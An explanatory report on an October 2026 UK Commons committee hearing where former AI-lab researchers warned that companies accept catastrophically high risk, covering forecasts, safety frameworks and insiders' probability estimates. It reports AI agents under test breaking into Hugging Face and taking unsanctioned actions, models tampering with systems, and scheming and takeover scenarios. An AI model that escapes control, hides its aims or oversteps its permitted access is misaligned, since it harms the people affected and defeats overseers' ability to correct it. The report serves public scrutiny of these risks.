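# The October 2026 warning to UK MPs that AI companies take "catastrophically high" risks

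## The hearing of 13 October 2026 and how it came about

On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee), a cross-party group of MPs in the UK House of Commons, held a public hearing on the safety of artificial intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company is willing to accept, so he was criticising the companies' choices as much as their technology. Kokotajlo also cited an employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, who saw a five per cent chance that AI is plotting against humanity. Three other researchers appeared alongside him. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared next, followed by government officials.

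The wording comes from Koopman's *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026), published in the London newspaper City AM. The account of what witnesses said relies on press reports like this one, not on the official transcript. The MPs promised a transcript the next day, in the BIST Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and the footnotes of their November report cite evidence by question number, which suggests that one exists. Press reports give short quotations, often without the question that prompted them, so some context is missing.

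### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The BIST Committee's report after the hearing, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), contrasts these models with conventional tools, which perform one specific task. Several events that led to the hearing involved *AI agents*, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

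*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans at virtually all tasks. It does not yet exist, and the dispute is over how soon the companies might build it and whether anyone could control it. Kokotajlo used a slightly stricter definition in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), a statement to US senators two weeks before the London hearing. He described systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach that point by automating AI research. If fully carried out, the plan would amount to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

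*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that has learned to satisfy a test instead of doing the task behind it is misaligned, but its developers may catch and correct the fault. *Loss of control* is more serious and means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Kanishka Narayan, now the UK's minister for AI, said in a written answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that models may behave in unintended ways and that this could lead to loss of control. *Scheming* is the technical name for what the hearing called plotting, in which an AI deliberately hides misaligned aims while it waits for a chance to act on them. Scheming would prevent the usual correction, because developers cannot fix a fault that the system is hiding from them.

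The day before the hearing, the House of Commons Library issued a briefing for MPs, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It described AI safety as an emerging field in which researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a name some newspapers still use. AISI works by agreement with the developers and is not a regulator. The BIST Committee later pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will learn of an accident, or that a company will act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

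### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a small group of MPs, none of them ministers, who scrutinise part of the government's work. This one examines the spending, administration and policies of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and its associated public bodies. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs it. In November 2026 it had eleven members: seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat.

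The committee was already examining AI in July, when it was still called the Business and Trade Committee. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a session on 8 July at which Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence. That inquiry was about jobs and companies, and the committee turned to catastrophic risk over the following three months.

Select committees get their powers from the standing orders of the House, principally No. 152. They can call witnesses, ask for documents, hold public hearings and publish reports with recommendations. By convention the government replies to a report in writing, normally within two months. Committees cannot make law, fine a company, block the release of a product or oblige a minister to adopt their advice. Most witnesses come by invitation, as the four AI companies did here. Such a hearing has its effect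 through publicity and the public record, since MPs can later hold companies and ministers to their answers.

### From the July break-in to the invitations

Parliament's questions began after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs a different select committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what it meant for the UK's safety framework, what rules required companies to report such events, how confident ministers were in the tests that developers run before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a lobbying role at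 Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She requested a reply by 18 September.

Five days after her letter, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that neither was acting responsibly (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Others, including Kokotajlo, had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying in his job, publicly backed Coxon's central warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above ten per cent. His support made it harder for an AI company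 to dismiss the complaint as that of one disaffected employee.

The timing of the statements added to their effect. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) put them alongside remarks that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had made days earlier about AI entering a frightening phase. Fortune (2026) linked the statements to that summer's incidents, in which models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, and reported that the incidents had also alarmed many researchers inside the companies.

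Westminster politicians responded quickly. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions in the Commons and acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. By 12 September more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing Burnham to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

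Others in the technology industry disputed Coxon's claims. Jones noted a suspicion that talk of extinction was "marketing hype" ahead of a stock market flotation, but he thought governments should step in either way.

Within a week, on 15 September, Byrne wrote to Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, calling the institute to give evidence on 13 October. Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Byrne's letter cited Coxon's resignation and warnings from Altman and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is good evidence that the resignation helped to bring about the hearing. No comparable document links the hearing to Onwurah's letter, which came from another committee and was addressed to someone else. Byrne also wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week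 later, welcoming the plan for a hearing on "trust and AI security" once Parliament returned.

On 22 September the MPs published their letters to the four companies, announcing them in the BIST Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). They set out three sets of questions that they might ask:

- Should AI companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
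- Would the companies accept a duty to report serious safety incidents? The MPs' examples were deceptive behaviour, the circumvention of safeguards, unauthorised replication (an AI copying itself without permission) and signs that human control may be failing.
- What stops competition between companies, or between countries, from driving safety standards down, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

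All three concern rules. The MPs did not propose to ask how likely a catastrophe is, although press coverage of the hearing emphasised that question. At this stage they still described the session as part of their work on the UK's economic strategy for AI.

### The missing witness

City AM also reported on 16 September that the committee had invited Coxon. "We'll see what he says", Byrne told the newspaper. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. He is not on the witness list that the BIST Committee published for its London session on 13 October, and the committee's notices give no reason.

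Coxon's absence from the list affects the value of the evidence, because he had worked at both of the companies under most scrutiny and had left one of them only five weeks before. The committee instead heard about OpenAI from Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left the company in 2024. Adler conceded that its internal culture might have changed since then.

### The three panels

The committee met in private at 1.15 pm in Portcullis House and opened the meeting to the public at 2 pm. The BIST Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the official notice of the session, lists three panels, starting an hour apart.

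| Start | Witness | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project |
| | Aengus Lynch | "AI Researcher" |
| | Steven Adler | Co-founder and chief scientist, Guidelight AI Standards |
| | Geoffrey Irving | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith | Head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic |
| | Tom Duff Gordon | Vice-president and head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, OpenAI |
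| | Owen Larter | Senior director, Google DeepMind |
| | Rob Sherman | Vice-president, global policy, Meta |
| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete | Director, AISI |
| | Cat Little | Permanent secretary, Cabinet Office |
| | Alexandra Jones | Director general for science, innovation and growth, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

This order let the MPs put the researchers' criticisms to the companies straight away, and then ask officials about both. At least three of the four company witnesses held policy posts. They could explain their employers' positions on regulation, but they did not train the models or run the safety tests.

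Parliament described the first panel as "former OpenAI and Anthropic employees" without saying who had worked where. Kokotajlo and Adler, two of the four, both worked at OpenAI. Adler was a researcher, and part of Kokotajlo's job was to forecast the future of AI. Kokotajlo told the US senators that he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

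Irving fits the description less well. His last known post before Resolution was in government, as chief scientist of AISI, and he was interviewed in that role on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*). He had also worked at OpenAI, but years earlier, and then at Google DeepMind. Unlike Kokotajlo and Adler, he has experience of testing the companies' models from outside. Irving, who spoke on the first panel, is also a former senior colleague of de Zoete, who spoke on the last.

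None of the witnesses other than Lynch is known to have worked for Anthropic. If Parliament's description is accurate and the listed witnesses were the ones who came, he must be the former Anthropic employee. This is an inference, since the committee listed him without any past or present employer, and his is the only career on the panel that remains unconfirmed.

On the day of the hearing, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the security service MI5, used his annual threat update to announce an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will draw on experts from AISI and other agencies. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported that McCallum said terrorists had already tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, and that he most feared its misuse in bioweapons.

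### The inquiry that followed

On 14 October the committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, and counted the previous day's hearing as its first session. Byrne said that MPs had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead", that the companies were in disarray over what the rules should be, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. This is the chair's summary, and he had taken a position before the hearing, telling City AM in September that voluntary self-regulation was unlikely to last as a safeguard.

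Byrne's committee chose to keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work conclude, with separate calls for evidence on specific questions, so that MPs can time their interventions to coming decisions and return to promises that companies or ministers have made. Select committees more commonly issue one general call for written evidence, take testimony for some months, report and move on. The committee said it would begin by assessing the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against what it had heard, including how companies test for safety and report incidents. Byrne also saw the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies as an opportunity to start settling international standards. The inquiry's first report came on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing.

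## The claim that the industry accepts far too much risk

Kokotajlo, who called the industry's risk tolerance "catastrophically high", also told the MPs, as Koopman reported, that companies were developing ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. Combined with his published work, these remarks amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.
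2. Nobody has a method that would assure human control of it.
3. Competition pushes each company to go ahead anyway.
4. The companies therefore accept a risk that no regulator would allow.

The comparison with regulators' limits is only implicit in his reported words. But calling a risk "catastrophically high" requires a standard, and the obvious one is the limits regulators set for other dangerous activities.

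Kokotajlo's charge is about how much risk AI companies are willing to accept, not how dangerous AI is. An airline that flew a plane its own engineers gave a one in ten chance of crashing would be accepting far too much risk, even if the engineers were wrong and the plane was sound. A careful airline might fly a dangerous plane because it had missed a fault. Evidence about what people in AI companies believe, and what they do despite those beliefs, therefore bears on the charge more directly than tests of the models do.

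### Aims, control and competition

The companies' aims are the least disputed part of the argument. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites Altman's statement that OpenAI was setting its sights on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's priorities in an essay published on 6 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Pachocki wants people to stay involved as AI improves itself, so his plan stops short of full recursive self-improvement. AI companies may also fail to reach their goal, and they have a commercial interest in sounding close to it.

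The companies' own senior staff concede a good deal about control. Pachocki wrote that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He took the break-in at Hugging Face to show how hard it is to make AI systems apply human values reliably in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more reassuring. The company considers it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that nobody has noticed. But the limitations it lists for this judgement include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

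Those limitations matter more for stronger models than for present ones. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore well supported for superintelligence, which neither company claims to have an assured way to control, but weaker for the models now in use. The claim also allows that the companies may find a method in time. Pachocki said that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions, build defensive systems and hold back further scaling when necessary. His plan includes using automated research to keep up with AI development. Gina Neff, who heads a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, objected that OpenAI was offering more internal AI agents instead of better guardrails, regulation or assurance.

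The claim about competition is harder to test, because a company that goes ahead may be responding to rivals or may think the risk is small. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, and the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Meanwhile, its researchers were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than any it had on sale. Anthropic thus carried on after raising its own estimate of the risk, but the episode does not show that it did so because of rivals.

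Rivalry affects what outsiders can learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a related complaint about OpenAI after Pachocki's essay. He said that if OpenAI wanted others in the industry to act together with it, it should release far more of the evidence that worried it.

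### Kokotajlo's forecasts

The sooner superintelligence could arrive, the more reckless the companies' behaviour is. Researchers probably will not learn to control it in time if it is a year or two away, the estimate on which Kokotajlo has staked his reputation. If it is twenty years away, they may well learn to control it first, and building today's models does not commit anyone to building superintelligence.

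*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors on 3 April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop month by month. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario has two endings: in one, the race continues and humanity permanently loses control, and in the other, the leading developers slow down and things turn out better. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered it as a prediction, not a recommendation. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

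*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, close to the forecast of $18 billion. Other correct predictions were that AI agents would appear as personal assistants but struggle to win widespread use, and that coding agents would become more independent. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, where the best model was forecast to score 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 but scored 74.5 per cent.

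Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now regard the scenario's prediction that coding would be automated in early 2026 as very accurate. The scenario also predicted that in the middle of the year the Chinese Communist Party would merge the country's AI projects and prioritise acquiring computing power, but by August there was no sign of this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also judges that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security against criminals and insiders that the scenario imagined for OpenBrain. The scenario put China about six months behind the frontier, close to the gap of about seven months that the three later measured. By then they put the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

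This is a respectable record for such a specific forecast, but the forecasters assessed it themselves. The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58 and 66 per cent when they grouped the predictions by category, and a median of 84 per cent when they counted each separately. To their credit, they put the lower figure in the headline. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was on pace with their central model but well behind the curve in that graph.

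AI's speedup of AI research lagged far behind the other measures. The forecasters attribute this partly to a downward revision of their estimate for early 2025. The scenario depends most on this measure, because going from automated programming to superintelligence within a year requires AI to accelerate its own development. A forecast could be accurate about revenue and data centres and still be wrong about that transition.

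Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates in both directions. Their forecasts use different milestones. Full coding automation is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for full coding automation earlier, and in November the group revised its view of the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

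| Date of forecast | Milestone | When expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

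When Kokotajlo addressed the MPs in October, his published view was an even chance before 2029. The November change came four weeks after the hearing and rests mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

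They then projected the new figure forward in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gave the second half of 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster staff say they work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched the new speed-up, gave February 2027. They also estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

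Such a large change based on one study calls for caution. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Lifland and colleagues published five days later. They conceded that haste might have left errors in the modelling, but doubted that these would overturn the conclusion. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or strict regulation would delay the predicted developments without proving the forecasts wrong.

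Kokotajlo's record is evidence about how fast AI advances, so his successes are a reason to take his dates seriously. They lend much less support to the scenario's darker ending, because revenue, test scores and the size of data centres are weak evidence of whether a superhuman system would obey its developers.

### What risk the safety frameworks accept

The companies could answer the charge by publishing the highest probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published set of rules for which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model reaches them. None of the 2025 versions gave a maximum probability of catastrophe.

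The frameworks are based on capability thresholds. METR (2025) compared several companies' frameworks and listed their common elements, including thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, protection of the model against theft, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting release. These thresholds specify when a company must add protections but not how much risk may remain afterwards, and METR noted that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be.

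Company bodies decide case by case how much risk is acceptable. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's arrangements for misaligned models. Anthropic committed to explaining how it had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but those figures set no limit on how likely such harm could be.

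*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' rules against accepted practice in risk management. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on terms that can't be measured, such as "severe" or "acceptable". The study also examined revisions that had made commitments vaguer or weaker. It concluded that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat from earlier commitments without a record of what changed and why.

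AI companies were still vague about the level of risk in 2026. Anthropic's August report sums up its main conclusions in phrases such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". Gioino reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was when the New York City Council questioned them on 5 October. The BIST Committee put missing risk thresholds first among the gaps it identified in November.

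Describing acceptable risk in words rather than numbers is defensible. Nobody has data on how often superintelligent systems escape control, so a figure such as 0.3 per cent would look more precise than the knowledge behind it, whereas testers can check a capability. But "low" can mean one in a hundred or one in a million, an enormous difference when the danger is to everyone alive. If a company leaves the word undefined, outsiders cannot show that it has exceeded its own limit. The published rules do not rule out a very high tolerance for risk, which supports part of Kokotajlo's case, but they do not establish that companies have one. The best evidence for that is what insiders say they believe.

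### A comparison with health and safety limits

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death that an activity may impose on a member of the public in the wider interest of society. For workers, who have some choice and receive a wage, the suggested limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. The HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable only below about 1 in a million a year. Between that level and the limit, whoever creates the risk must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

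Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above ten per cent. If it is exactly ten per cent and the yearly risk, *p*, is constant, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* is about 0.0105, or 1.05 per cent a year. That is about 105 times the HSE's limit. The limit allows a risk of about 0.1 per cent over ten years, so AI would meet it only if the ten per cent figure were about a hundred times too high.

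The comparison is imperfect, and some of its faults overstate how far the companies exceed the limit while others understate it. The figure of 105 is too low in one respect, because the limit applies to an individual, typically someone who lives near a hazardous site. If everyone in the UK faced a separate 1 in 10,000 risk, about 7,000 people would die each year and the country would carry on, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. The HSE treats large accidents more strictly for a similar reason. It suggests that the risk of a major industrial site causing an accident that kills fifty or more people is intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. A risk of 1.05 per cent a year is about 52 times that rate, and extinction would be far worse than such an accident.

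Differences in the quality of the evidence weaken the comparison. Safety engineers can use the failure rates of valves and pumps and decades of accident records, although they also need modelling and judgement for the rarest disasters. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates lack both a suitable set of past cases and an established theory. But an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high, and regulators do not normally allow a hazardous activity just because its risk is unknown.

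The constant yearly rate is also a simplification. Kokotajlo's argument places most of the danger around the arrival of superintelligence, so the risk might be small in one year and far above the average in another. The ten per cent figure covers AI as a whole, whereas the HSE judges one activity or site at a time. Even if the risk were divided equally among five developers, each would be about twenty times over the limit.

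The remaining difficulty is how to account for AI's benefits. Society tolerates chemical plants because it wants their products, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its November report by citing estimates that AI could eventually make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger. Faster medical research might also save many lives that would be lost if AI development were paused. The HSE's method allows for such benefits when the risk is below its upper limit. Above that limit, an activity must be made safer or stopped unless there are exceptional reasons to let it continue.

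Even a modest estimate of the danger from AI implies that the companies are taking a risk no regulator would allow, though the arithmetic cannot settle how dangerous AI is. A one per cent chance of extinction in the next decade would be about ten times the limit. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to hold that the true figure is tiny, that no such figure is meaningful, or that the companies would not reduce the danger by stopping.

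### Slower progress, ordinary technology and the race

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubts the short timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as on clever researchers, so shortages of other inputs would soon limit the gains from automating the researchers. The AI Futures Project takes a milder version of this argument seriously, and its members lengthen some of their forecasts to allow for scarce data and research steps that cannot be sped up.

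If Erdil is right, researchers and governments have more time to find methods of control. But slow progress would have to be close to certain to answer Kokotajlo's charge. Even a one in five chance of AI surpassing every human expert within two years, with no assured method of control, would be a large risk. Opinion elsewhere moved towards shorter timelines in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought that an AI takeover might be possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also reported that many people were sceptical.

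Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Erdil and reject the idea of a sudden arrival. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to reorganise around them. They argue that a capable model's power depends on what people connect it to, and that people can limit this power with ordinary measures such as restricted access, monitoring, audits and fail-safes. Controlling AI would then resemble computer security, which is never finished or guaranteed but works tolerably well. This challenges the demand for an assured method of control, which few technologies have met.

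Their account fits hospitals and banks better than it fits AI companies. A developer's staff can use a new model to work on the next one immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed concerns this setting. If the estimate is correct, slow adoption in the wider economy offers little protection against what happens inside a few laboratories. If it turns out to be a product of ambiguous evidence, the case for treating AI as an ordinary technology becomes much stronger.

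The objection closest to the companies' own thinking is that the danger is serious, but one company stopping on its own would not reduce it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, when many organisations can build powerful systems, safety depends on how carefully each trains its models, how well it can inspect them, and whether it will hold one back. If a careful company withdrew, less careful ones would be left to build the most advanced systems.

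This affects what it means to "accept" a risk. If the world would face a ten per cent chance of catastrophe without Anthropic and nine per cent with it, the company has lowered the total risk by one percentage point rather than imposed a nine per cent risk. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic to check them. Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and together they may create the race that each cites as its excuse. A company that starts building frontier models also speeds up its rivals by showing them what is possible and giving them more to lose by falling behind.

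Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues want the whole industry to pause, rather than one company alone, followed by an international agreement that would bind the less careful developers as well. They also argue that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, so winning the race would give China the technology that the United States was trying to develop first. An agreement would need China's consent and a way to check that everyone complied. Without those, Amodei's objection to a single company pausing would also apply to a whole country.

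## The estimate of a five per cent chance that AI is plotting against humanity

Insiders' beliefs are the best available evidence of how much risk AI companies accept, and the London hearing made another of these beliefs public. City AM summarised the five per cent estimate without naming the Anthropic employee who made it or the AI it concerned, and the figure's meaning depends on both.

### Where the figure comes from

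The only known source is a one-sentence summary that City AM attached to Koopman's article on the hearing. According to the summary, "a former OpenAI researcher" told MPs about an Anthropic employee who "considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity". The speaker was very probably Kokotajlo, whom the headline describes in almost the same words, although Adler, on the same panel, was also a former OpenAI researcher. City AM published the article at 3.49 pm, less than two hours after the public session opened and long before any official transcript could exist.

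The employee's name, the exact words and the occasion of the estimate remain unknown. Kokotajlo covered much of the same ground in his spoken statement to US senators on 30 September but gave no such figure. The BIST Committee promised a transcript, which should show the wording but may not identify the employee, because Kokotajlo may have been describing a private conversation.

The public has the figure at third hand, because Kokotajlo passed on someone else's opinion and a newspaper shortened what he said. Conditions on an estimate are easily lost this way. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. The full headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included the time limit, but CBS News left it out of *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Without the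 time limit, readers cannot convert the estimate into a yearly risk or compare it with a safety standard.

### What the employee could have meant

To "consider" a five per cent chance may mean to believe the estimate is right, or it may mean to examine it as a hypothesis, for instance by asking what a company should do if the chance were that high. In the second case, the remark would not show what anyone at Anthropic believes. City AM's phrase "AI plotting" also has no tense, so it could refer to AI now or in the future.

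If the employee did believe it and meant a model that Anthropic already has, then by their estimate there is a one in twenty chance that a system with access to the company's code and research is hiding its aims from the people who built it. That would call for immediate action, such as cutting the model's access to the training of its successors. The estimate would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's public position. In its August risk report, the company calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to ten per cent, which would include the employee's estimate.

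If the employee meant a future model, the estimate doesn't apply to the systems people use today. It would be relevant to what a company should have to show before it trains its next model, but how relevant would depend on which model the employee meant and how soon it was expected.

The employee might also have meant AI in general, at any time. Five per cent would then be low compared with the views of AI researchers who spoke publicly that autumn. Anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe mainly by hiding its aims must think scheming at least as likely as the catastrophe, because the scheming has to come first. An employee who gave scheming only a five per cent chance of ever happening would be much more optimistic than Hubinger, and it would be odd for Kokotajlo to cite that employee as a warning. The employee therefore more likely meant a present model, though this inference rests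 on what it would make sense for Kokotajlo to say, not on a record of what he said.

One employee's estimate may not be typical of the company. Axios quoted an Anthropic insider as saying that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, others at the company may put the chance as high or higher. But this is also one person's impression, and Anthropic has not published a staff survey on the question.

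### Hubinger's figure and other estimates

Hubinger's estimate is much better documented. He gave it in a post under his own name, responding to Coxon's resignation. AJ Bell quoted the post, in which he added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The newspaper site GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from current models "low". He worried that AI might soon improve itself to the point where it endangered humanity, but he did not explain how it would kill everyone.

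Hubinger was estimating how likely people are to die, by whatever route. The Anthropic employee who gave the five per cent figure was apparently estimating how likely an AI is to have hostile hidden aims, whether or not it ever acts on them. A person could hold both views if they thought that present models are probably harmless but that much more capable ones probably will not be.

Other people's estimates add to the confusion because they cover different events. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, told the New York City Council that he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", Gioino reported. Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He was answering a question about his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, and said he hated the term. In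 a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune, the typical respondent also answered five per cent, but the question was about human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Anthropic employee | AI plots against humanity | Unknown | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
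| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic and OpenAI | Humanity loses control of AI | None given; "on the current path" | More likely than not |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | AI takeover | None reported | About one in three |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Typical researcher in the 2022 survey | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | None reported | 5% |

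### How scheming would work

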